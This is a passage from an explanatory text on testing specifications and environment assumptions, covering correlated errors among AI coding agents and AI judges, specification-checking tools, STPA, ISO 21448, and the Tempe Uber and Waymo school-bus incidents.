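
Even if the proof removes all doubt about safety when the specification is sound, overall confidence is now 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.5, or about 92%. The engineers should therefore be slightly less confident with both a successful test and a successful proof than they were with the test alone.

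Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. But the weak specifications in the example are realistic, since some verified specifications in the *Spec-Harness* study had no postcondition.

### AI models that write and check the same work

A developer can now easily ask one AI model to write a program and several others to write alternatives or look for errors, so it matters whether the models make the same mistakes.

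Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the programs produced, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million further inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

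Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes *through* all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle can be huge even though a much smaller one would contain them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. This part seems more difficult than ambiguous, since fitting inside a circle has a clear meaning.

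Changing the programming language did not remove the problem. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs share, but it still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for three. It helped most with unusually bad programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, compared with 419 for the worst group of three.

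Shared errors also affect models that grade other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not make their errors more independent.

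Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also underrated more accurate models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong.

Part of the agreement probably arises because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against interpreting raw agreement without allowing for this. It also measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one of them is wrong. For four example pairs answering difficult science questions, this rate ranged from 2% to 47%. Somebody choosing a model to check another's work could therefore gain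 a lot by measuring it first.

Errors can be highly correlated even among models from rival companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Based on earlier research, the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters reduces the variance of the error by only about 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 67% if the errors are independent. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, however. If three sensible forecasters all give an event a 30% chance and it happens, they are all wrong by the same amount.

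Kim and colleagues recommend comparing an AI judge's marks with known correct answers, separately for each model it grades. This is straightforward for multiple-choice questions, but for a specification, the correct answers have to come from people who know what the system is for.

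## Testing a specification before the system is built

People who know what a system is for can help test its specification before anyone builds the system. The reverse-thrust specification is a useful example because its mistake is already known. It makes reverse thrust depend on wheel pulses, on the false assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Each method can be judged by whether engineers who had never heard of aquaplaning would have found the mistake by using it.

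### Looking for contradictions and empty statements

In a *consistency check*, engineers write their statements in logic and use a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to find out whether the statements can all be true together. The reverse-thrust statements pass because they are all true of a parked aircraft, with its wheels still, its sensors sending no signal and its reverse thrust unavailable. The check would expose the false assumption only if somebody added the fact that tyres can slide without turning.

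A *vacuity check* looks for statements that hold only because their condition never arises. Suppose an engineer adds a requirement that a light must warn the pilots if the aircraft is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning. A solver would report that the system meets this requirement even if it has no light, because the specification assumes that the wheels always turn when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

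A tool can check whether a requirement's condition can ever arise by replacing the required response, "a light warns the pilots", with something impossible. If the requirement still holds, the condition can never arise. The engineers then have good reason to re-examine their assumption, because it excludes a situation that one of them thought deserved a warning. This check only covers situations that someone has already thought of.

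Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM, who published an early method for finding vacuity in 1997, reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. Later papers make weaker claims. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, says that vacuous properties "often" signal problems. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, mentions reports that engineers do not consider every vacuous result a problem. The 20% figure comes from one company's hardware work, so it may not apply to other systems.

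Vacuity checks usually need a model of the system as well as the specification. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes a version that needs only the specification. This version detects specifications that have a simpler equivalent, which turn out to be the ones that a system can satisfy only vacuously.

Missing a vacuous statement can have serious consequences. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, describes a verified smart contract (a program that handles money on a blockchain) whose specification was partly vacuous. In January 2022 the company Notional Finance found that the contract, already in use, would have let somebody spend the same money twice. Manual inspection had missed the flaw.

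### Checking how much the specification leaves open

A specification can be consistent and still require almost nothing. IronSpec, a set of tools for testing specifications, includes a simple check for this. It flags the specification of any part of a program if the conditions on the result never mention the input or leave all or part of the output unconstrained.

Goldweber and colleagues ran the check on six real verified systems and found five specification bugs in three of them. Four came from medium-severity flags, and each took less than an hour to confirm. Two were in an Amazon Web Services encryption library, whose specification was so weak that an encryption program could return a single zero byte for every message and still pass verification. The actual programs seemed correct in all five cases, but a later change could break them without the verifier detecting the error.

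*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) tests more precisely whether a specification allows more than one answer. It calls a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and *weak* if it allows several for some input. To show that a specification is strong, the tool proves that any two results that satisfy it for the same input must be equal. To show that it is weak, the tool alters the program, keeps the versions that the verifier still accepts, and looks for an input on which one of them gives a different answer from the original.

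One program in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the real program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks in this way and disagreed with the benchmarks' own labels for 16.3% of them. In the hand-labelled benchmark, 20 of 218 labels differed, and 19 of those 20 called a specification strong when it was provably weak. The original labels recorded a different property, whether a specification captured the intended task, so not every disagreement is a labelling mistake.

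The reverse-thrust specification is strong in the sense that it allows exactly one output for every input, pulses or no pulses, but it is still wrong. A weak specification can be adequate, for instance if a customer will accept any free seat on a train.

### Deriving consequences, including bad ones

Engineers can also choose a particular case, decide what should happen in it, and use a verifier to prove that the specification matches that decision. Goldweber and colleagues call these small proofs *spec-testing proofs*. Some check that the specification accepts a good result or a valid input, and others check that it rejects a bad one. If a proof fails, the engineer tries to prove the opposite, which would show that the specification allows the bad result or forbids the good one. If neither proof succeeds, the verifier may just need more help to complete one.

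For reverse thrust, an engineer might start by checking two expected consequences of the specification, that it is unavailable in flight and that it is available while the aircraft is moving on the runway. The specification passes because the proofs of both consequences use the same false assumption that the designers used.

The test becomes much more informative if the engineer removes that assumption and asks whether anything bad is now possible. A solver would find two kinds of case:

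- The aircraft is moving on the runway, its wheels are not turning, and reverse thrust is unavailable.
- The wheels are turning, the aircraft is not moving on the runway, and reverse thrust is available.

The first case describes aquaplaning, although the solver's input contains nothing about water. Engineers who had never heard of aquaplaning would still know to ask a pilot or a tyre manufacturer whether an aircraft can move along a runway without its wheels turning. They can do the same with each assumption on their list in turn. The method does not show which of the resulting cases happen in reality, and it cannot remove an assumption that nobody has written down.

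Some evidence suggests that such tests are useful. IronSpec's methods together found ten bugs in the six verified systems, and the systems' developers confirmed all ten. But the study cannot show how many remained.

### Altering the specification

*Mutation testing* checks the tests themselves. Engineers make a small change to the specification, such as replacing "at most" with "less than", and see whether any test gives a different result. If none does, the tests do not cover whatever the change affected.

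Suppose the engineers have two test scenarios for reverse thrust: a parked aircraft with no pulses and a rolling aircraft with pulses from all its wheels. They then change "the wheel sensors are sending pulses" to "the sensors on both main legs are sending pulses". Both versions give the same result in each scenario, so the engineers need a third scenario in which only one leg has touched down, as was the case for nine seconds at Warsaw. To write it, they must decide what should happen then. However, small changes to a sentence about pulses are unlikely to produce a sentence about water on the runway.

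Once there is a proof that a program meets its specification, IronSpec mutates the specification to make it stricter and repeats the proof. If the program meets the stricter version too, the program does something that the original specification did not require, and an engineer has to decide whether it should have. Sometimes the looser version was deliberate. The method may find nothing if the program and the specification contain the same mistake.

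*MutDafny* (2025) alters the program and checks whether it still verifies against the specification. Its evaluation covered 794 programs, and a manual check of a subset of the results found five weak specifications. A person still has to judge each change that passes verification, which limits how many a team can examine.

### Running the specification in front of experts

Few pilots can read logical formulas, but an *animator* lets them watch what a specification does. This tool executes the specification without a finished program. It displays the current state and the events that could happen next, and the user picks an event. If the result looks right, the engineers save the sequence of events and replay it after each later change.

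*IVOIRE* (2022), a project report on validating formal models, explains how to organise this work into *validation obligations*, the method Mashkoor and colleagues tried on the European train control document. Each obligation links a requirement to one or more tasks. Each task specifies the model, the technique and its settings, for example "replay this landing on version 3 and check that reverse thrust is available at the end".

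The obligations have to hold at every stage as engineers add detail to the model. Engineers can also make simplified views for different people, so that a pilot sees the landing and an electrician sees the sensors. *IVOIRE* leaves open exactly how a check on one of these views carries over to later versions of the full model.

In the reverse thrust example, the engineers might build the animation on their assumption that the aircraft and its wheels always move together. A pilot could then try every available event without seeing the problem. If the animation lets the wheels and the aircraft move separately, the pilot can choose a landing with sliding tyres and see the system block reverse thrust. An experienced pilot might notice the missing case even in the first version and ask how to simulate a wet runway, but relying on this would be risky.

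The train study, where animation uncovered around 40 issues, is the better evidence that it helps. Mashkoor and colleagues also animated a specification for a car's exterior lights and speed control. This revealed errors in the requirements and let people with no formal training examine the model by using it. Neither study had a comparison group. Animation also covers only the sequences people try, and some specifications allow so many possible events that engineers have to restrict the model before they can run it.

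### Deciding what the words refer to

Everyone watching an animation may agree that reverse thrust should work "on the runway" but mean different things by it. Jackson's designations, the written rules for recognising when a basic term applies, require engineers to settle questions such as whether a taxiway counts and whether an aircraft has landed if only one leg is down.

Engineers first choose a small set of basic terms that people can recognise reliably, then write a rule for each, and finally define every other term from these. "Flight" is a poor basic term for an airline's software, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two aircraft can fly the same one. "Take-off" and "landing" are better, and engineers can use them to define a trip as a take-off and the next landing of the same aircraft.

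Jackson's warehouse example shows how defining a specification's terms carefully can expose an assumption. Expected stock is, by definition, everything that has come in minus everything that has gone out. Actual stock is what somebody would count on the shelves. Saying that the two are equal is an assumption about the world, and theft would make it false. Engineers who have only the one term "stock" cannot state that assumption.

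The same confusion is possible with reverse thrust. If "moving on the runway" is defined as the wheels turning, the assumption connecting them is true by definition and gives no information about aircraft. If an observer instead recognises movement by watching the aircraft pass the runway lights, and turning by watching the wheels, the assumption can be tested. These separate definitions also make it obvious that a taxiing aircraft's wheels can turn when it is not on a runway.

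Designations do not show whether a claim is true, and Jackson accepts that every rule will have hard cases. His evidence is examples such as the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, so it is unclear how many mistakes the method would prevent on an average project. Still, writing a few sentences for each term takes little effort. Jackson also points out that without these rules, readers tend to reinterpret the words of a claim that seems false instead of questioning the claim.

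### Prototypes

A prototype is a cheap, incomplete version of the system. Engineers build the part they are least sure about, let people use it in conditions as realistic as practical, and revise the requirements based on what they observe.

What engineers can learn depends on which part of the system they test. A mock-up of the cockpit would show whether pilots understand why the reverse-thrust lever will not move, but probably nothing about tyres. Towing a real wheel and sensor along a wet track would test the assumption directly, and might reveal aquaplaning to engineers who had not expected it. They would still need a reason to wet the track, but if they tested in all weathers, they would eventually test in the rain.

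*Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared seven teams that developed the same small program, three by prototyping and four from specifications. The prototyping teams used about 45% less effort and wrote about 40% less code. Their programs were easier to learn and use but scored somewhat lower on functionality and robustness. Seven teams are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, but the pattern is plausible, because people who try a prototype notice what is awkward about it more readily than what it would do in a rare emergency.

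### Starting from the losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the emergencies. It has four steps, which would go roughly like this for reverse thrust:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The losses include deaths and damage to the aircraft. One hazard is an aircraft that cannot slow down enough on the runway, and another is reverse thrust in flight.
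2. **Draw the control structure.** The pilots command the software, the software controls the reversers, and the wheel sensors send information back to it.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Withholding reverse thrust from an aircraft that has just landed is dangerous.
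4. **Explain how each could happen.** The software might withhold reverse thrust because it wrongly treats the aircraft as airborne. It would do so if the pulses stopped, so the analysts look for everything that could stop them, such as a broken wire, a failed sensor, locked brakes or sliding tyres.

The fourth step helps engineers find the mistake, even though the mistake can cause trouble without any component failing. Engineers who had never heard of aquaplaning might not list sliding tyres, but they could see from locked brakes alone that an aircraft can move without its wheels turning. They could then add the missing requirement that reverse thrust must remain available after landing when the wheel pulses stop.

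If they used the weight on both main legs instead, they would have to repeat the analysis. Asking again how the software could wrongly treat the aircraft as airborne might then lead them to consider a landing on one leg.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that, in comparisons with older methods of hazard analysis, STPA found all the causes they did and many more, often involving software. This is encouraging, but Leveson and Thomas advocate the method, and a longer list of possible causes does not by itself show that a system will have fewer accidents. The analysis also depends on which losses the analysts list in the first step. If they omit residents getting stuck outside, an analysis of the care-home door may focus entirely on strangers.

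Applied to reverse thrust, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it would reveal | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | Nothing, unless someone adds that tyres can slide | The missing fact |
| Vacuity check | That the assumption excludes a case covered by another requirement | A requirement about that case |
| Check for several possible answers | Nothing | – |
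| Removing an assumption | That the aircraft might move with its wheels still | A judgement on whether this happens |
| Altering the specification | That no test covers a landing on one leg | A decision about what should happen |
| Animation | The refusal of reverse thrust, if wheels and aircraft can move separately | An expert who tries it |
| Designations | That the assumption is a claim someone can test | The test |
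| Prototype on a track | Missing pulses when the tyre slides | A wet track |
| STPA | Ways the pulses could stop after landing | Knowledge of wheels and brakes |

STPA and removing an assumption seem the most useful here, because both lead engineers to the dangerous case without requiring them to think of it in advance. They also complement each other, since STPA can uncover unwritten assumptions but depends on the analysts' knowledge, while removing an assumption is mechanical but works only on written ones.

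### Comparing two formalizations by the same AI model

When an AI model translates a request into a formal specification, asking it several times and accepting the most common answer can select a wrong specification, as Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. One task asks for the largest position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 attempts by the model Qwen3.6-Flash, five were correct, but eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 as an answer for every list, so a vote would choose the wrong specification. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the only right answer is 1 (counting positions from 0), but these eight specifications also accepted −1.

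Dai and colleagues try to make such mistakes less likely to repeat by having the model write in two deliberately different languages:

1. The model writes ten ordinary specifications, called seeds.
2. An algorithm cuts the seeds into pieces and builds two small languages from them. Both languages can express every seed, but they divide it up differently, so the model cannot copy the structure of a formula from one to the other.
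3. The model writes ten specifications in each language.
4. A solver compares them, and the method accepts a specification only if it is provably equivalent to one in the other language.

The researchers call these *contrapuntal languages*, after independent melodies that fit together. They tested the method on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. A specification counted as correct if it accepted right outputs and rejected the outputs of faulty programs. The first row below is an average over three model settings:

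| | HumanEval+: two languages | HumanEval+: voting | LiveCodeBench: two languages | LiveCodeBench: voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted specifications that were correct** | 67% | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| **Tasks with an accepted specification** | 30% | 73% | 9% | 49% |

The method is more reliable mainly because it is more cautious. The seeds included a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, so voting must have accepted wrong specifications for many tasks. Rejecting a task is usually better than accepting a wrong specification, since somebody can still look at the task. But about a third of the specifications the new method accepted on HumanEval+, and about two-fifths on LiveCodeBench, did not pass the test for correctness. Some of these may have failed only because the solver ran out of time.

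Writing the specifications in different languages made their errors slightly less alike. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10% on LiveCodeBench. When the two were in different languages, these rates fell to 22% and 6%.

Two specifications can agree without being independent, since the same model wrote both from the same request and the same seeds. In 39% of its 216 failures, the method accepted something wrong, and in most of those cases none of the seeds was correct.

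The two versions also share any mistake in the request. If engineers asked for software that allows reverse thrust when the wheel sensors send pulses, a model could write this correctly in both languages, and the solver would correctly prove that the two versions agree. That agreement is evidence that the model translated the request consistently, but it doesn't show whether the rule works on a wet runway.

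Disagreement may be more informative. One task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but the description didn't explain what to do if the word to look for is empty. Eight of ten specifications in one language required the answer "false" for the empty word, while all ten in the other required "true". The benchmark's answer was "true", but either reading is reasonable. Comparing the specifications revealed a question that only the user could answer, and that a simple vote would have hidden. The researchers noticed this single case while examining results by hand, so it is unclear how often disagreement would reveal a real ambiguity.

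### Tracing each clause to a requirement

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a different approach, a system called VeriSpecGen. An AI model first splits the request into short requirements that each describe one behaviour. For the request "find the most frequent element", the list must not be empty, no other element may occur more often than the one returned, and a stated rule must decide ties.

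The model then writes tests for each requirement, including valid results, wrong results and invalid inputs, and records which requirement each test belongs to. Next it writes the specification in Lean, with a separate clause for each requirement if possible. Proof software checks the specification against the tests. If the specification wrongly accepts 2 as the answer for the list 1, 2, the model uses the record to trace the failed test to the rule about ties and repairs only that clause. Once every test passes, the model tries to write new tests that the specification fails.

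Ye and colleagues evaluated the results on a benchmark whose own tests the system never saw:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Repeated revision, with the model judging its own work | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Repeated revision with tests, but no separate requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without the final attempts to break the specification | 81.0% | 48.9% |
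| VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

Some of the gain for Claude Opus 4.5 came from having up to 25 chances to revise. But the other revision methods allowed the same number, so the separate requirements probably helped too. They mattered more for the weaker model, which did worse with tests alone than with a single attempt.

The weak point is the source of the expected answers, which in this evaluation was an AI-written program called the test oracle. If a model misunderstood the request, the same mistake could appear in the list of requirements, the oracle and the specification, and every test would pass. For reverse thrust, the oracle would probably check wheel pulses.

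Unlike the Lean specification, the list of requirements is in ordinary language, so a pilot could read "reverse thrust is available when the wheels are turning" and object to it. Ye and colleagues did not test whether people catch mistakes this way, but they suggest using human feedback instead of the AI-written oracle for tasks that have no trusted program to supply the answers.

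## Testing in use and building a safety case

A pilot who reads a list of requirements can object only to mistakes that show up on paper. Many false beliefs about the world appear only when real people use the system in real conditions. Engineers can look for them through trials, gradual release, and monitoring for as long as the system runs.

### Trials with representative users

Suppose the supplier of the care-home lock repeats its trial with residents instead of volunteers. How the supplier chooses the residents matters more than how many it chooses. If 10% of residents would share a password, a random sample of 20 has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of including none of them, so the trial will probably reveal the problem. If the manager picks 20 residents with good memories, the trial probably won't reveal it, and a sample of 200 picked the same way might not either.

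The trial should also include night staff, visitors and deliveries. It should run for several weeks, because residents may start sharing passwords only after forgetting their own a few times. Some important events, such as a fire alarm, may not happen in that time, so the supplier has to stage them. A staged alarm can show whether residents get out, but not how often alarms happen, so the supplier should keep its results separate from those of ordinary use.

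Even if none of 20 randomly chosen residents shares a password, the supplier can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of the home's residents would share one.

### Comparing a simulator with new data

No trial can cover every combination of speed, weather and fault, so engineers also rely on simulators, which often share the designers' assumptions about the world. To check those assumptions, engineers have to compare the simulator's predictions with field data that they did not use to build or adjust it. A simulator usually has many adjustable settings, and with enough of them engineers can reproduce almost any past records without getting the causes right. Similarly, guidance in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* requires developers to test a machine learning model on data it did not learn from.

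For the level crossing whose gate needs 10 seconds to come down, engineers adjust a simulator until it matches the records from January to June. Before looking at the records for July to December, they write down the simulator's prediction that 20 of the next 1,000 trains will arrive less than two seconds after the gate closes. If the actual number is 24, chance could easily explain the difference, since the standard deviation is about 4.4. If it is 45, the simulator is almost certainly wrong about something.

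The engineers should also compare the train speeds and closing times separately, because two errors can cancel out in the total. If they then adjust the simulator to match the new records, they need fresh records to test it. Records from the same crossing also cannot show whether the simulator would work for a crossing with faster trains. To test that, the engineers could set aside all the data from one crossing and try to predict it from the others.

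### Releasing in stages and monitoring assumptions

In a staged release, a company first gives a system to a few users or runs it in a few places, and expands only if the results stay within limits set in advance. This exposes fewer people to a fault before somebody notices it. The method works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If a fault causes trouble once in a million miles on average, a first stage of 20,000 miles has about a 2% chance of revealing it.

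Environment assumptions (E) can also become false long after the last stage. For each important assumption, engineers can decide in advance what to measure and what they will do if it fails:

| Assumption | What to monitor | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trains approach the crossing at under 20 metres per second | The speed of each train at the sensor | Order trains to slow down, and post staff at the crossing |
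| The gate closes within 10 seconds | The time from each command to closure | Stop trains before the crossing until somebody repairs the gate |
| Residents keep their passwords private | Spot checks on who comes in | Put a receptionist at the door |

Measuring whether the assumption still holds is better than waiting for accidents. A gate that has slowed from 8 seconds to 9.5 needs a mechanic, even if it has not caused a collision.

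Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had to respond quickly to such a problem in 2026. On 20 April, one of its empty cars reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected that the water might be impassable but only slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The same day, Waymo began to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent fix.

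Waymo's restriction in effect added an assumption to E, that a car on a fast road will not meet deep water. Waymo became responsible for keeping that assumption true through weather controls and changes to its maps. When the company found that its cars might drive into closed construction zones on freeways, it similarly restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software, according to NHTSA.

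Such problems keep appearing. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### How ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios

All of these incidents can happen without a broken part. The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe. ISO (2022) published ISO 21448 to cover the hazards that remain when nothing malfunctions. These hazards can come from an inadequate specification, such as one that omits an unusual road sign, or from limited technology, such as a sensor with too short a range.

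The standard defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", which on its own would remove the difference between a purpose and a specification. But it also defines an "insufficiency of specification", and a specification can be insufficient simply because it contributes to hazardous behaviour. The standard therefore gives engineers a term for what went wrong with the care-home door, a term Ladkin found missing from IEC 61508.

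ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here are illustrations:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian uses a crosswalk, and the car stops | Low sun dazzles the camera, and the car may miss a red light |
| **Unknown** | Nobody thought of a brass band in the road, but the car stops for it anyway | Nobody thought of a brass band in the road, and the car drives into it |

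Developers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe by changing the car's design or restricting where people use it. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, they aim to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones.

One way to search is to combine conditions at random in a simulator. In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025), whose company sells tools for this kind of testing, recommends mixing weather, road layouts, faults and other drivers' behaviour. He also recommends testing at the edges of the permitted conditions, such as when snow starts to fall on a car restricted to snow-free roads. In one of his examples, a delivery robot stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from reaching the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that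 a robot could be unsafe while doing nothing. Random mixing might reveal such a case, but only if the simulator includes wheelchairs and somebody has specified that blocking one is a failure.

Field records can give a rough idea of how much remains unknown. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If engineers sort 10,000 road encounters into types, and 20 types occur only once, about 0.2% of future encounters will be of unseen types. The estimate depends on how finely they divide the types and on conditions staying the same, and it doesn't show how many of the new types will be dangerous.

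### What a validation target can show

Developers who follow ISO 21448 set an *acceptance criterion*, the tolerable level of risk, such as one accident in a certain distance. They then set a *validation target*, a test result that would justify claiming they have met the criterion, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The lower the tolerable risk, the longer the failure-free test must be, so the number of hours can be enormous.

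A long test distance is not enough, however. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2022) points out that the standard sets no minimum requirements for the scenarios that testing must include. Suppose the criterion allows one hazardous event per million kilometres, so the target is 3 million kilometres without one. If a car meets a stopped school bus every 100,000 kilometres on average, it will meet about 30 during the test. Handling all 30 correctly shows, with 95% confidence, only that it mishandles fewer than about one in ten.

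That is consistent with the criterion, because a car that got one bus in ten wrong would cause one hazardous event per million kilometres, but few parents would accept such a car. If the company did all its testing in the school holidays, the car might meet no school buses and still reach the target.

ISO also describes validation as assurance that a system will meet the acceptance criteria for the *identified* hazards. A hazard that nobody has identified has no criterion of its own, so developers depend on the general search for unknown scenarios to find it.

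### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
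|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

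Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing. It could still guess a path for types of object that usually had a goal, such as vehicles and bicycles, which it assumed would follow their lane, but it gave no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk there and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

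The gap was a little narrower than this suggests. The NTSB also explains that the software might have predicted a path across the road for someone it had continuously recognised as a pedestrian, but it never recognised her as one.

The sensors had detected her in time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. Based on the speeds and braking limits in the NTSB's report, it could have stopped within those limits in about 42 metres. By the time the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it no longer could. The software then delayed braking for another second. Uber had designed it to do this because it was worried about violent braking after false alarms, and it relied on the operator to intervene.

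The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber certainly wanted its car to avoid hitting people, so the requirement (R) was there, but the design depended on two false assumptions in E: that pedestrians would cross at crosswalks, and that the operator would be ready to take over. Uber could have checked both. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day on about 500 feet of that road, though a nearby concert probably raised the count, and it does not show how many people crossed. But the central strip had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and signs next to it told pedestrians not to cross,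 so someone had evidently thought people might cross there.

The road's accident record listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries near the site in ten years, so it would not have revealed the danger. Uber could also check the assumption about operators, since a camera in the car filmed them. While the car was moving on public roads on that trip, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console.

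### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas and many other parts of the United States have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until it has finished loading or unloading. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week by then, NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been other incidents.

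Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that the company knew about the requirement. The cars had already stopped, or were stopping, because of the bus. But Waymo had also designed them not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

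The requirement to stay stopped was therefore known but not met. Waymo's fix made staying stopped for the bus take priority over getting out of its way. The recall report doesn't show whether the specification had already ranked the two. If it had, the cars violated their specification, and verification should have caught the problem. If it had not, the cars may have conformed to a specification that left out what to do when two rules conflict. In the Tempe case, by contrast, the designers had not allowed for something that people do.

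The incidents also show that a staged release may reveal little about rare events. Waymo first released the software on 20 August but did not deploy it broadly until mid-September. The first event it later attributed to the fault was on 22 September. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If only 1% of the fleet had been using the software, a single citation would have taken more than a year, on average.

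Citations are a poor way to detect the fault because police see few of the buses that the cars pass. Waymo could detect it much sooner by counting every stopped school bus its cars met and every time a car moved off too early. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents.

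Waymo validated its fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. But on 12 January 2026 another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, and the cause seems to have been different. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were out.

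A fix for the rule about priority vehicles could work perfectly and still not prevent this. The requirement was the same, but this time the car failed to meet it because E included the false assumption that the remote assistant would answer correctly. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

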